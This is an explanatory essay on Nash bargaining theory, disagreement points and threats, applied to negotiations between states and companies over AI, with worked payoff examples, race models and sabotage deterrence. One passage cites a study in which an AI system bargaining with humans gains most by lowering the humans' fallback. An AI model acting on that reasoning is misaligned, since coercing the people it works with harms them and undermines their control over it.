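# Disagreement points and threats in bargaining over the gains from AI

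## The bargaining problem and the disagreement point

A bargaining problem arises when several agreements would benefit two parties, but each party prefers a different one. An employer and a union face this problem when they negotiate a wage, as do two countries when they negotiate terms of trade. The outcome usually depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. For example, a worker with a second job offer can hold out for more than a worker without one. The mathematician John Nash gave a precise account of this dependence in the early 1950s, now called the Nash bargaining solution.

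States could bargain in this way over the gains from artificial intelligence, as could companies, or a government and the companies under its jurisdiction. They could divide income, in the form of profits, licence fees and taxes, and decide which countries may buy the most advanced chips and who may use the most capable models. They may also want influence over how people use AI, such as a say in safety rules or in which military uses to rule out. A developer and the cloud company that runs its models might bargain over revenue alone, whereas two governments would probably bargain over chips, money and rules together.

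To analyse any of these negotiations, a theorist needs to know the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point. The set of possible agreements contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach together. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs (d1, d2) that they get if they make no deal. Many authors call this the threat point. Each party's payoff at the disagreement point is its fallback.

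The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives an example in which Claudia and Laura want the same bottle of wine. If their claims add up to one bottle or less, each receives what she claims. If they claim more, they fight, and each gets a payoff of −1, which is worse than having no wine. The disagreement point is therefore (−1, −1) rather than (0, 0), even though neither has any wine to begin with. A party's fallback is what it would get if talks failed, which may be much worse than its present position.

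Since a fight would hurt Claudia and Laura equally, they split the bottle equally. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analysed a dispute between Luke and Matthew in which conflict is the worst possible outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Matthew can press for better terms because failing to agree would hurt him less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "threat advantage".

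### Nash's solution

Before Nash, economists tended to think that theory could only narrow the outcome of bargaining to a range, and that a vaguely defined "bargaining ability" determined where in that range the outcome fell. Nash first worked on the question as an undergraduate, in a paper for an elective course in international economics, according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). The published version, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), assumes two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. It measures payoffs in utility, a number that expresses how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, based on the gambles that party would accept.

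The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks,

(x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2),

where x1 and x2 are the payoffs under the agreement and neither party gets less than its fallback. Nash did not start from this product. He started from four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should meet, and proved that only the product rule meets them all:

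- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

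Scale invariance largely explains why the rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains rather than their sum. Measuring party 1's utility in units a hundred times smaller multiplies all of party 1's gains by 100. Every product is then also multiplied by 100, so the agreement with the largest product stays the same. The agreement with the largest sum would shift in party 1's favor, although nothing real had changed.

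The full proof uses all four axioms. Scale invariance lets Nash set both fallbacks to zero and choose units that place the agreement with the largest product of payoffs at (1, 1). Every possible agreement then lies on or below the line where the payoffs sum to 2. If one lay above it, the parties could run a lottery between that agreement and (1, 1), with nearly all the weight on (1, 1), and their expected payoffs would have a product slightly above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum.

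Nash then draws a square with one side along that line, symmetrical between the parties and big enough to enclose all the possible agreements. If the parties could choose any point in the square, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Their real set of options is smaller but still includes (1, 1), so by independence they choose it as well.

### The formula for dividing money

The solution becomes much simpler under transferable utility, the assumption that value can pass from one party to the other one for one, like money. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack can swap a few small goods but have no money. Under the product rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, though these gains can't be compared because each person's utility has its own arbitrary units. Now suppose that the numbers were money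 values and that the two could pay each other. Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack, and pay Jack 5, so each would gain 9. As Nash puts it, each bargainer gets the same money profit when they have a common medium of exchange.

The general formula takes a few lines to derive. Let S stand for the total gains, everything the parties could divide if they agreed. An efficient agreement uses all of S, so party 2 gets S − x1, and the parties maximize

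(x1 − d1) × (S − x1 − d2).

Whatever x1 is, the two factors add up to S − d1 − d2, the gain from agreement. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting x1 − d1 equal to S − x1 − d2 gives

x1 = (S + d1 − d2)/2,

and party 2 gets (S + d2 − d1)/2. In other words, each party receives its fallback plus half the gain from agreement. If the fallbacks add up to more than S, there is no gain to share and the parties have no reason to deal.

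Suppose two parties are dividing total gains of 100, and their fallbacks are 20 for party 1 and 10 for party 2. Agreement gives them 70 more than their combined fallbacks. Each party gets its fallback plus half of that 70, so the split is 55/45. The product of their gains over their fallbacks is 35 × 35 = 1,225. If party 1 took 65 instead, those gains would be 45 and 25, and their product would be only 1,125.

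Party 1 can do better than 55 by changing the fallbacks before the talks. It might build something useful to it without a deal, such as a domestic supply of chips, and raise its own fallback by 10. Or it might find a way to cut off a supply that party 2 relies on, and lower party 2's fallback by 10.

| | Fallbacks | Gain from agreement | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 and 10 | 70 | 55/45 |
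| Party 1 raises its own fallback by 10 | 30 and 10 | 60 | 60/40 |
| Party 1 lowers party 2's fallback by 10 | 20 and 0 | 80 | 60/40 |

Party 1 can shift the split equally well by raising its own fallback or by lowering party 2's, because the fallbacks enter the formula only through the difference d1 − d2. Each unit that party 1 adds to that difference, in either way, gains it half a unit in the agreement. A fallback of 0 leads to the same terms whether it results from bad luck or from sabotage, because in Nash's model two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point are the same problem and have the same solution (Kibris 2008).

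Only building can create value, however. If the talks fail, the parties have 40 between them after party 1 builds and 20 after it harms. If the talks succeed, they divide 100 in both cases, and party 1's extra 5 comes out of party 2's share. Building therefore adds nothing to a successful deal unless it also raises S, as a new chip plant or a better model well might. Whatever party 1 spends on changing the fallbacks reduces the parties' combined wealth by that amount.

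This arithmetic rests on some demanding assumptions. Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the fallbacks are fixed. His 1953 paper covers threats that the parties choose for themselves. Using money in place of utility also works only if an extra unit is worth about as much to a rich party as to a poor one. That is a fair approximation for a licence fee, but it is more doubtful for gains large enough to change a country's standing, where a party that dislikes risk would tend to get less than the formula gives it. A say over military uses of AI is more like Jack's knife than cash, because a government may be unable to trade it for anything at a steady rate.

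The exact tie between raising one's own fallback and lowering the other party's depends on the symmetry axiom. Many economists drop that axiom and let party 1 take some fraction p of the gain from agreement, perhaps because it is the more patient of the two. Party 1 then gets d1 + p(S − d1 − d2). With p = 0.7 and the same starting fallbacks, it gets 69. Raising its own fallback by 10 increases its payoff to 72, while lowering party 2's by 10 increases it to 76. Party 1 gains more from lowering party 2's fallback than from raising its own whenever p is above one half, and less when p is below one half.

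*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the Nash solution to a division between humans and an AI system. As the AI's bargaining weight approaches 1, the agreement approaches the one that is best for the AI among those that leave humans no worse off than their fallback. If the two sides are dividing a fixed sum of money, the AI in this limiting case gains nothing from improving its own fallback, but gains one unit for every unit by which it lowers the humans' fallback.

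### Prediction, recommendation and enforcement

Nash was not entirely clear about whether the product rule is a forecast or a recommendation. He described the solution as the satisfaction that each party "should expect to get", but he also wrote of "fair bargains". The difference matters when one party can harm the other. Read as a forecast, the rule predicts that rational parties who understand each other's positions will settle on 60/40 after party 1 has acquired the means to hurt party 2. Few people would defend 60/40 as a recommendation, since it would mean that party 1 deserves 60 because it can do damage.

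The philosopher John Rawls held that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Other philosophers, including David Gauthier and Ken Binmore, have nonetheless built theories of justice on bargaining models. These models appeal partly because people have good reason to comply with terms that leave them better off than no agreement would. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no single rule for dividing gains is clearly best, because each one violates some property that seems reasonable.

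If states and companies expect fallbacks to determine the terms of a bargain, they have a reason to invest in their fallbacks, and so to race or to threaten, whether or not anyone considers the terms fair.

The economist Thomas Schelling criticized the forecast in 1958. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, he argued that rational expectations do not suffice to justify the symmetry axiom, and that theorists had almost never defined what counts as an agreement. He imagined two players who may divide a sum if they agree before a bell rings at midnight. However much they talk beforehand, there must be a last moment when a player can still change an offer, and at that moment both must choose simultaneously, without communicating or seeing what the other does.

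Small details of procedure can determine the outcome. Suppose the players keep whatever part of the sum they have agreed on by midnight and lose only the part still in dispute. Neither has any reason to concede, since a player loses a disputed dollar whether he gives it up or keeps claiming it, so both claim the whole sum and get nothing. Nash's axioms leave such rules out, so his solution is a better guide to talks whose procedure favours neither side and does not penalise compromise. Real negotiations over treaties and contracts may not meet that condition.

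Nash's solution also assumes that the parties will keep the deal they make. It applies to cooperative games, which the economist John Harsanyi, in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, defined as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Nash recognized the difficulty himself, remarking that "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Serrano (2004) quotes this remark in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* and adds that the theory identifies payoffs but does not explain how to impose them.

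Two companies in one country can usually rely on a court to enforce their deal, but two governments have no comparable enforcer. AI makes this worse because the balance of power between them may shift quickly after they sign. Party 2 might accept 45 today and still doubt that party 1 will keep delivering it once party 1 has pulled far ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. Party 2 may then turn down the 55/45 split, even though its fallback is only 10.

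## What happens between states if no deal is reached

The worked example took fallbacks of 20 and 10 as given. Two governments bargaining over AI would have to estimate theirs, and their estimates would depend on what they expect to happen if talks fail. Both might keep developing AI as fast as they can. One might pull so far ahead that the other could no longer resist it. A state that feared this might sabotage or attack its rival's projects. Or someone might lose control of a very capable system, which would harm everyone.

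The table gives each outcome a pair of invented payoffs, with the leader's first. Total gains are 100 throughout.

| If the talks fail | Fallbacks | Gain from agreement | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 30 and 10 | 60 | 60/40 |
| The leader becomes dominant | 70 and 0 | 30 | 85/15 |
| Each side sabotages the other | 5 and 5 | 90 | 50/50 |
| A catastrophe harms both | −40 and −40 | 180 | 50/50 |

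Since only the difference between the two sides' fallbacks affects the split, sabotage and catastrophe lead to the same equal terms. But the level of the fallbacks determines how much the sides gain by agreeing. Each side gains 45 from a deal if the alternative is sabotage, and 90 if it is catastrophe. A leader that expects to become dominant gains only 15, which may not outweigh intrusive inspections and the risk that the other side cheats.

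In practice neither government would know which outcome to expect, so its fallback would be an average weighted by probability. Suppose that both expect the race to continue but see a 15 percent chance that it ends in catastrophe. The fallbacks become 19.5 and 2.5, and the split is 58.5/41.5. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, at −400 each, the split would be the same, but the gain from agreement would rise from 78 to 186. A disaster that would hurt both sides equally, however large, makes both more eager to settle but gives neither a bargaining advantage.

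The dominance row assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, would let one state overpower another that has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a small bomb smuggled into the country. Fearon points out that North Korea has a minuscule economy and about 2 percent of China's population, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

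If Fearon is right, the second row exaggerates the leader's advantage. Fallbacks of 50 and 20, for example, would give a split of 65/35. But his argument is strongest for matters that a state would risk nuclear war over. A nuclear threat is much harder to believe in a dispute about licence fees or access to chips, where the follower could still do very badly without a deal.

### Three models of the race

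Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs that make racing look necessary, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing defeats its own purpose. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to learn how to control it because only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so the 70 in the table might go to them rather than to the state.

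Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers not to race as long as it expects the other not to race either. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. So a state does better on average by not racing if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other won't race. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

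That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 9, each state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that the other won't race. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. Someone who thinks war and loss of control are unlikely would probably choose a number well above 2.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about races that are already under way. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

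leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/q, but the leader makes an expected loss unless V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With I = 10, q = 0.5 and D = 100, it runs from 20 to 120. Doubling D would raise the upper end to 220. Players would deploy just as early, and more of those deployments would have an expected loss.

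Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, and the cost of war does not cancel out. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth more than 120 to be attractive, and this threshold rises with the cost of war. In the AI race, a state that waits can still be ruined by its rival's mistake.

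The contrast with the nuclear case depends on what happens when a player waits. Tan's follower assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, as it would under an agreement binding both players, it would be worth zero and the nuclear calculation would apply to AI as well. Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize would also help. In the example, a share of about 45 percent would raise the point at which players deploy from 20 to 220, the level that is best for them jointly.

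*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the size of a potential catastrophe can determine whether states race. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much of the prize the winner takes. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses creates no such risk but moves more slowly.

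Suppose that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If C is above about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each is willing to pause only if it expects the other to. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

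When one state is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states act alike, it is willing to join a mutual pause once C exceeds about 0.4. The follower is willing only once C reaches about 2.8, because it would probably lose a careful contest and has more to gain from a reckless one.

The catastrophe cancels out for Tan, but it matters in this model because a state that holds back makes it less likely. When the states are level and one pauses alone, the risk falls from 15 percent to about 12 percent, because the careful state sometimes wins. If both pause, the risk disappears. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

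In Roussel and colleagues' model, a paused state can still win, so a pause is closer to very careful development than to a halt. The leader keeps its 73 percent chance of taking everything. The follower might reasonably ask for something in return for accepting those odds, but the model includes no way to compensate it.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because fear of losing control has spread. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onward. This is fairly weak evidence about the people who would decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he places a high value on W and not much weight on C.

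### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state used AI to make a bid for dominance, rival great powers would sabotage its project before it succeeded. States that expected this would avoid making such bids. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

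A follower would like this arrangement because its share under the bargaining formula rises from 15 to 50 if it can replace dominance with mutual sabotage as the expected result of failed talks. It need not sabotage anything, as long as the leader believes it would. The leader has an equally strong reason to protect its data centres or hide its progress, since it would lose 35.

It is doubtful that the leader would believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites, and they could rebuild after a strike. The saboteur would also risk retaliation. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Promoting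 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misplaced, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage. They add that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a threat can deter without a precise red line.

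This answers some of the objections better than others. Secret cyberattacks are hard to punish because they are hard to trace, but they may only delay a large project. Missile strikes would do more damage, but everyone would know who had launched them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. In that case a rival might have no time to respond, even if it noticed at once. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that noticing would also be harder than the proposal assumes.

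The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from the sabotage itself. In the table's terms, the leader gets about 5 either way, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the leader down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. But the objection suggests that threats alone are a poor way to stop a determined state. A settlement that gave the leader 50 in return for stopping would give it a much better reason to do so.

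Sabotage could also lead to war. If it had a 20 percent chance of starting a war worth −100 to each side, the fallbacks of 5 would drop to −16. The split would stay equal, but only because the example assumes that both sides would suffer equally. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high both in a world of sabotage threats and in one where the United States races for dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they reflect a real trade-off, since sabotage threats might slow AI development and leave more time for safety work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also accept that deterrence could lead to escalation, but note that a race could too. They expect any deterrence regime to be temporary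 because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

A state could launch a preventive attack even if no one had adopted MAIM. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter in the RAND collection, considers such an attack the most relevant path from an AGI race to war. Leaders would have to want to stop a rival's project and think that doing so was worth risking the likely retaliation. Their beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do, so Fearon's argument would prevent an attack only if they found it convincing. The state ahead in the race might also attack, to protect its advantage. But Mueller notes that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

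### When the two sides assume different baselines

No one can decide which row of the table applies. Either state can start a race or a sabotage campaign on its own, but restraint without a treaty requires both to hold back. Each government therefore has to guess what the other would do.

Small changes in a state's estimate of whether its rival will build superintelligence can reverse its own decision to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If the United States cared only about its own survival, it would build superintelligence, but it would stop if it lowered its estimate for China to 5 percent.

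Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who assume there will be a race without a deal may be misjudging what they have to offer. They would see a promise to slow down as a concession, while Chinese officials would see it as an offer to stop causing a problem. Acting on that assumption could also start a race, which is why Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to avoid provoking one.

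Different baselines also produce incompatible claims. A leader that expects to become dominant will claim 85, and a follower that expects the race to continue will claim 40, for a total of 125 when there are only 100 to divide. A deal is still possible, because the leader would accept anything above 70 and the follower anything above 10, but each would have to take less than it thinks its position justifies. If each side expected to become dominant, no division of 100 would satisfy both.

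The side that fears catastrophe more can end up with a worse deal. Suppose that, if talks fail, the leader expects the race to continue and values that outcome at 30, while the follower expects a catastrophe and values it at −40. If each knows what the other believes, the formula gives the leader 85 and the follower 15, which is what the follower would get from a dominant rival. Both governments therefore have a reason to play down the dangers of AI while they negotiate, even if they take them seriously in private.

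A state that can't tell which outcome to expect could prepare for several. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. These measures would improve its fallback if the race continued, a rival pulled ahead or someone attacked its data centres. They would probably help much less in a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

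## Nash's model of threats chosen before bargaining

A government that expects to bargain over AI can decide in advance how it will behave if the talks fail, and tell the other side. It might threaten to cut off chip exports, for example, or to sabotage its rival's data centres. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled threats like these. Instead of taking the disagreement point as given, the parties create it themselves, in four steps:

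1. Each party chooses a threat without knowing what the other will choose.
2. The parties tell each other their threats.
3. Each party makes a single demand, at the same time as the other.
4. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. If they aren't, both parties must carry out their threats.

The third step causes a problem because almost any split could result. If party 1 demands 55 out of 100, party 2 does best by demanding 45, and if party 1 demands 70, party 2 does best by demanding 30, as long as its fallback is worth less than 30. Each of these pairs of demands is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither party could do better by changing only its own demand.

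Nash solved this problem by smoothing the game. He supposed that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so the chance of a deal falls gradually, rather than all at once, as their demands rise above the total. As this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, only one outcome remains, the Nash bargaining solution (summarized in Abreu and Pearce, 2007, *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*).

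To see why, suppose that the fallbacks are 30 and 20, and that the parties are considering a 65/35 split. If talks collapsed, party 1 would lose 35 and party 2 would lose 15. Suppose also that asking for one more unit raises the chance of collapse by 4 percentage points. Party 1 would then face an expected loss of 1.4 for a gain of at most 1, so it should ask for less. Party 2 would face an expected loss of only 0.6, so it should ask for more. At 55/45, each would lose 25 from a collapse, so the expected loss from asking for one more unit almost exactly equals the expected gain, and neither party has reason to change its demand. This reasoning requires both parties to see the same risk. A party that overestimates the risk of collapse will ask for too little.

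### The threat game with transferable utility

Threats are easiest to analyse when the parties can pay each other. Party 1 then gets (S + d1 − d2)/2 and party 2 gets (S − d1 + d2)/2, as before. The threats don't affect S, so party 1 wants to maximise d1 − d2 and party 2 wants to minimise it. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one party gains what the other loses.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of this kind has a value, v. Party 1 has a threat that keeps the difference from falling below v on average, and party 2 has one that keeps it from rising above v. Either threat may be a gamble between several actions. The final payoffs are

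party 1: (S + v)/2

party 2: (S − v)/2.

Suppose two states are dividing total gains of 100, and each can be Quiet or Hostile if the talks fail. Quiet might mean developing AI separately, and Hostile might mean cyberattacks and export bans. The table lists party 1's action and payoff first.

| If the talks fail | Fallbacks | Difference | Sum | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet/Quiet | 30 and 20 | 10 | 50 | 55/45 |
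| Hostile/Quiet | 25 and −5 | 30 | 20 | 65/35 |
| Quiet/Hostile | 0 and 15 | −15 | 15 | 42.5/57.5 |
| Hostile/Hostile | −10 and −30 | 20 | −40 | 60/40 |

Party 1 gets more by threatening to be Hostile, whether party 2 chooses Quiet (65 rather than 55) or Hostile (60 rather than 42.5). Party 2 also gets more by threatening to be Hostile, whether party 1 chooses Quiet (57.5 rather than 45) or Hostile (40 rather than 35). Both therefore choose Hostile, v is 20, and they agree on a 60/40 split. Neither party carries out its threat, but party 1 gets 5 more than it would if both had chosen Quiet.

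In this model, a threat is worth making whenever it would lower the other party's fallback by more than the threatening party's own. When party 1 switches to Hostile while party 2 is Quiet, party 1's fallback falls by 5 and party 2's by 25. Party 2 then responds with its own threat, because this would lower its fallback by another 25 but party 1's by 35.

The threats also lower the sum of the fallbacks from 50 to −40. This is harmless in Nash's model, where the parties always agree, but real talks sometimes fail by accident. Suppose they fail with probability f, and the formula still sets the terms when they succeed. Party 1 then expects 60 − 70f if both parties make threats and 55 − 25f if neither does. If f is above one in nine, the threats make even party 1 worse off. Yet both parties would still choose Hostile until f reached one in six, at which point party 2 would do better to drop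 its threat.

### Would a party carry out its threat?

The weakest part of the model is the rule that parties must carry out their threats. In the example, once talks had failed, each party would do better by being Quiet than by carrying out a threat to be Hostile, whatever the other did. Party 1 would get 30 rather than 25 if party 2 was Quiet, and 0 rather than −10 if party 2 was Hostile. If neither party could bind itself to its threat, each would expect the other to back down, and they would split the gains 55/45.

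The ability to bind oneself is therefore valuable, leaving aside what a party must give up to acquire it. The split is 65/35 if only party 1 has this ability and 42.5/57.5 if only party 2 has it. A government might bind itself by passing a law that automatically bans exports if there is no deal by a certain date, though it could repeal the law.

A threat can work even if the other side only half believes it. Suppose that party 2 can't bind itself and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that party 1 would be Hostile. The expected fallbacks are then 27.5 and 7.5, and the split is 60/40, halfway between the outcomes with no threat and with a fully credible one. The doubts raised in the previous section about sabotage therefore reduce its bargaining value but don't eliminate it.

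Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, says they accepted that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and hence irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could still be rational. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that Nash's threats suit bargaining between people, who often can't credibly commit to acting against their own interests. Treutlein also thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. If they refused, a threat would no longer change how the gains are split, and making one would only add to the damage if talks failed.

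### Threats in a long dispute

Commitment matters less when a dispute lasts a long time. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, the parties keep affecting each other's payoffs while they bargain, as two countries do before they sign a trade treaty. In each period, each party makes a demand and chooses an action, such as Quiet or Hostile. Once they agree, they sign an enforceable contract that sets their payoffs from then on.

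So far the model allows almost any efficient division, because different expectations about the future can support different deals. Abreu and Pearce make the prediction much more precise by adding a small chance that either party is stubborn. In the simplest case, a stubborn party makes the same demand and takes the same action in every period until its demand is met, however much this hurts it. An ordinary party can pretend to be stubborn, and if both do so, each waits for the other to give in. A party that stops being Hostile reveals that it was pretending, which amounts to conceding, so it has a reason to continue even though nothing forces it to.

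Suppose the payoffs in the example are yearly amounts, party 1 demands 60, party 2 demands 50, and both are Hostile until one concedes. Party 2 would get 40 a year by conceding but gets −30 while it waits, so it loses 70 a year by waiting. Party 1 would get 50 by conceding but gets −10 while it waits, so it loses 60. Each would get 10 a year more if the other conceded than if it conceded itself. Party 2 is in the weaker position because it loses more by waiting for the same gain.

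If genuine stubbornness is rare enough, party 2 almost always gives in at the start. More generally, Abreu and Pearce prove that each party can get nearly the payoff it would receive in Nash's threat model by demanding that payoff and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side agrees. This holds even if the other side's stubborn types follow more complicated strategies, such as changing their demands over time.

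The result is less exact when stubbornness is merely uncommon. If each party, having taken up its position, has a one in 1,000 chance of being genuinely stubborn, Abreu and Pearce's formula implies that party 2 gives in immediately about 63 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is 86 percent. The rest of the time, agreement is delayed and both parties suffer the hostility that remains hypothetical in Nash's model.

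Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game than in Nash's original one. They add that the analysis can cover stochastic games, where the parties' circumstances change over time, as they would in an AI race. But the analysis fits an export ban, which a government can renew month by month and lift once there is a deal, better than a missile strike on a data centre, which it can't withdraw after carrying it out.

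The result also depends on the contracts. Without them, a party can't guarantee the other any particular share of future gains, and the model again allows many different outcomes. This limits what the result implies for governments, which have no court to enforce their deals.

Pretending to be stubborn can also fail if the other side can leave. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 8*, presents a result by the economists Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel for cases where each party has an outside option, a payoff it can get by leaving the talks for good. If party 1 poses as stubborn and offers party 2 only 20, but party 2 can get 25 by leaving, party 2 will leave, so party 1 gains nothing by posing. If both parties have outside options that are better than conceding but worse than the normal bargain, they settle on normal terms at once.

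### Commitments by AI systems

AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, models how they might use this ability. It was published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, who might be negotiating over computing power, a legal settlement or the design of a successor they will train together.

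Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if talks fail. The program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Bargaining begins at a time T, when both agents know which program the other has committed to. Before T, they choose when to commit, what to find out about each other and whether to prepare longer. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, might help them verify each other's commitments.

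In Nash's model, the parties choose their threats simultaneously and learn each other's threats before making demands. DiGiovanni's agents can commit at different times, gradually, and with mistaken beliefs about each other. An agent may also choose not to learn what the other has done. If Bob knows that Alice will not see his commitment, he has less reason to rush into an aggressive one. But Bob might avoid learning about Alice's commitment for the same reason, and then neither would know what the other had ruled out.

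DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example, party 1 might commit to being Hostile and to demanding 65, thinking that party 2 can't bind itself. Party 2 might make the same mistake about party 1 and commit to demanding 57.5. Their demands add up to 122.5, so they carry out their threats and get −10 and −30. If they had learned of each other's threats before making demands, as in Nash's model, they would have settled on 60/40. Better commitment technology could make threats more believable but also make disasters more likely, unless the programs also let the agents renegotiate when their demands clash.

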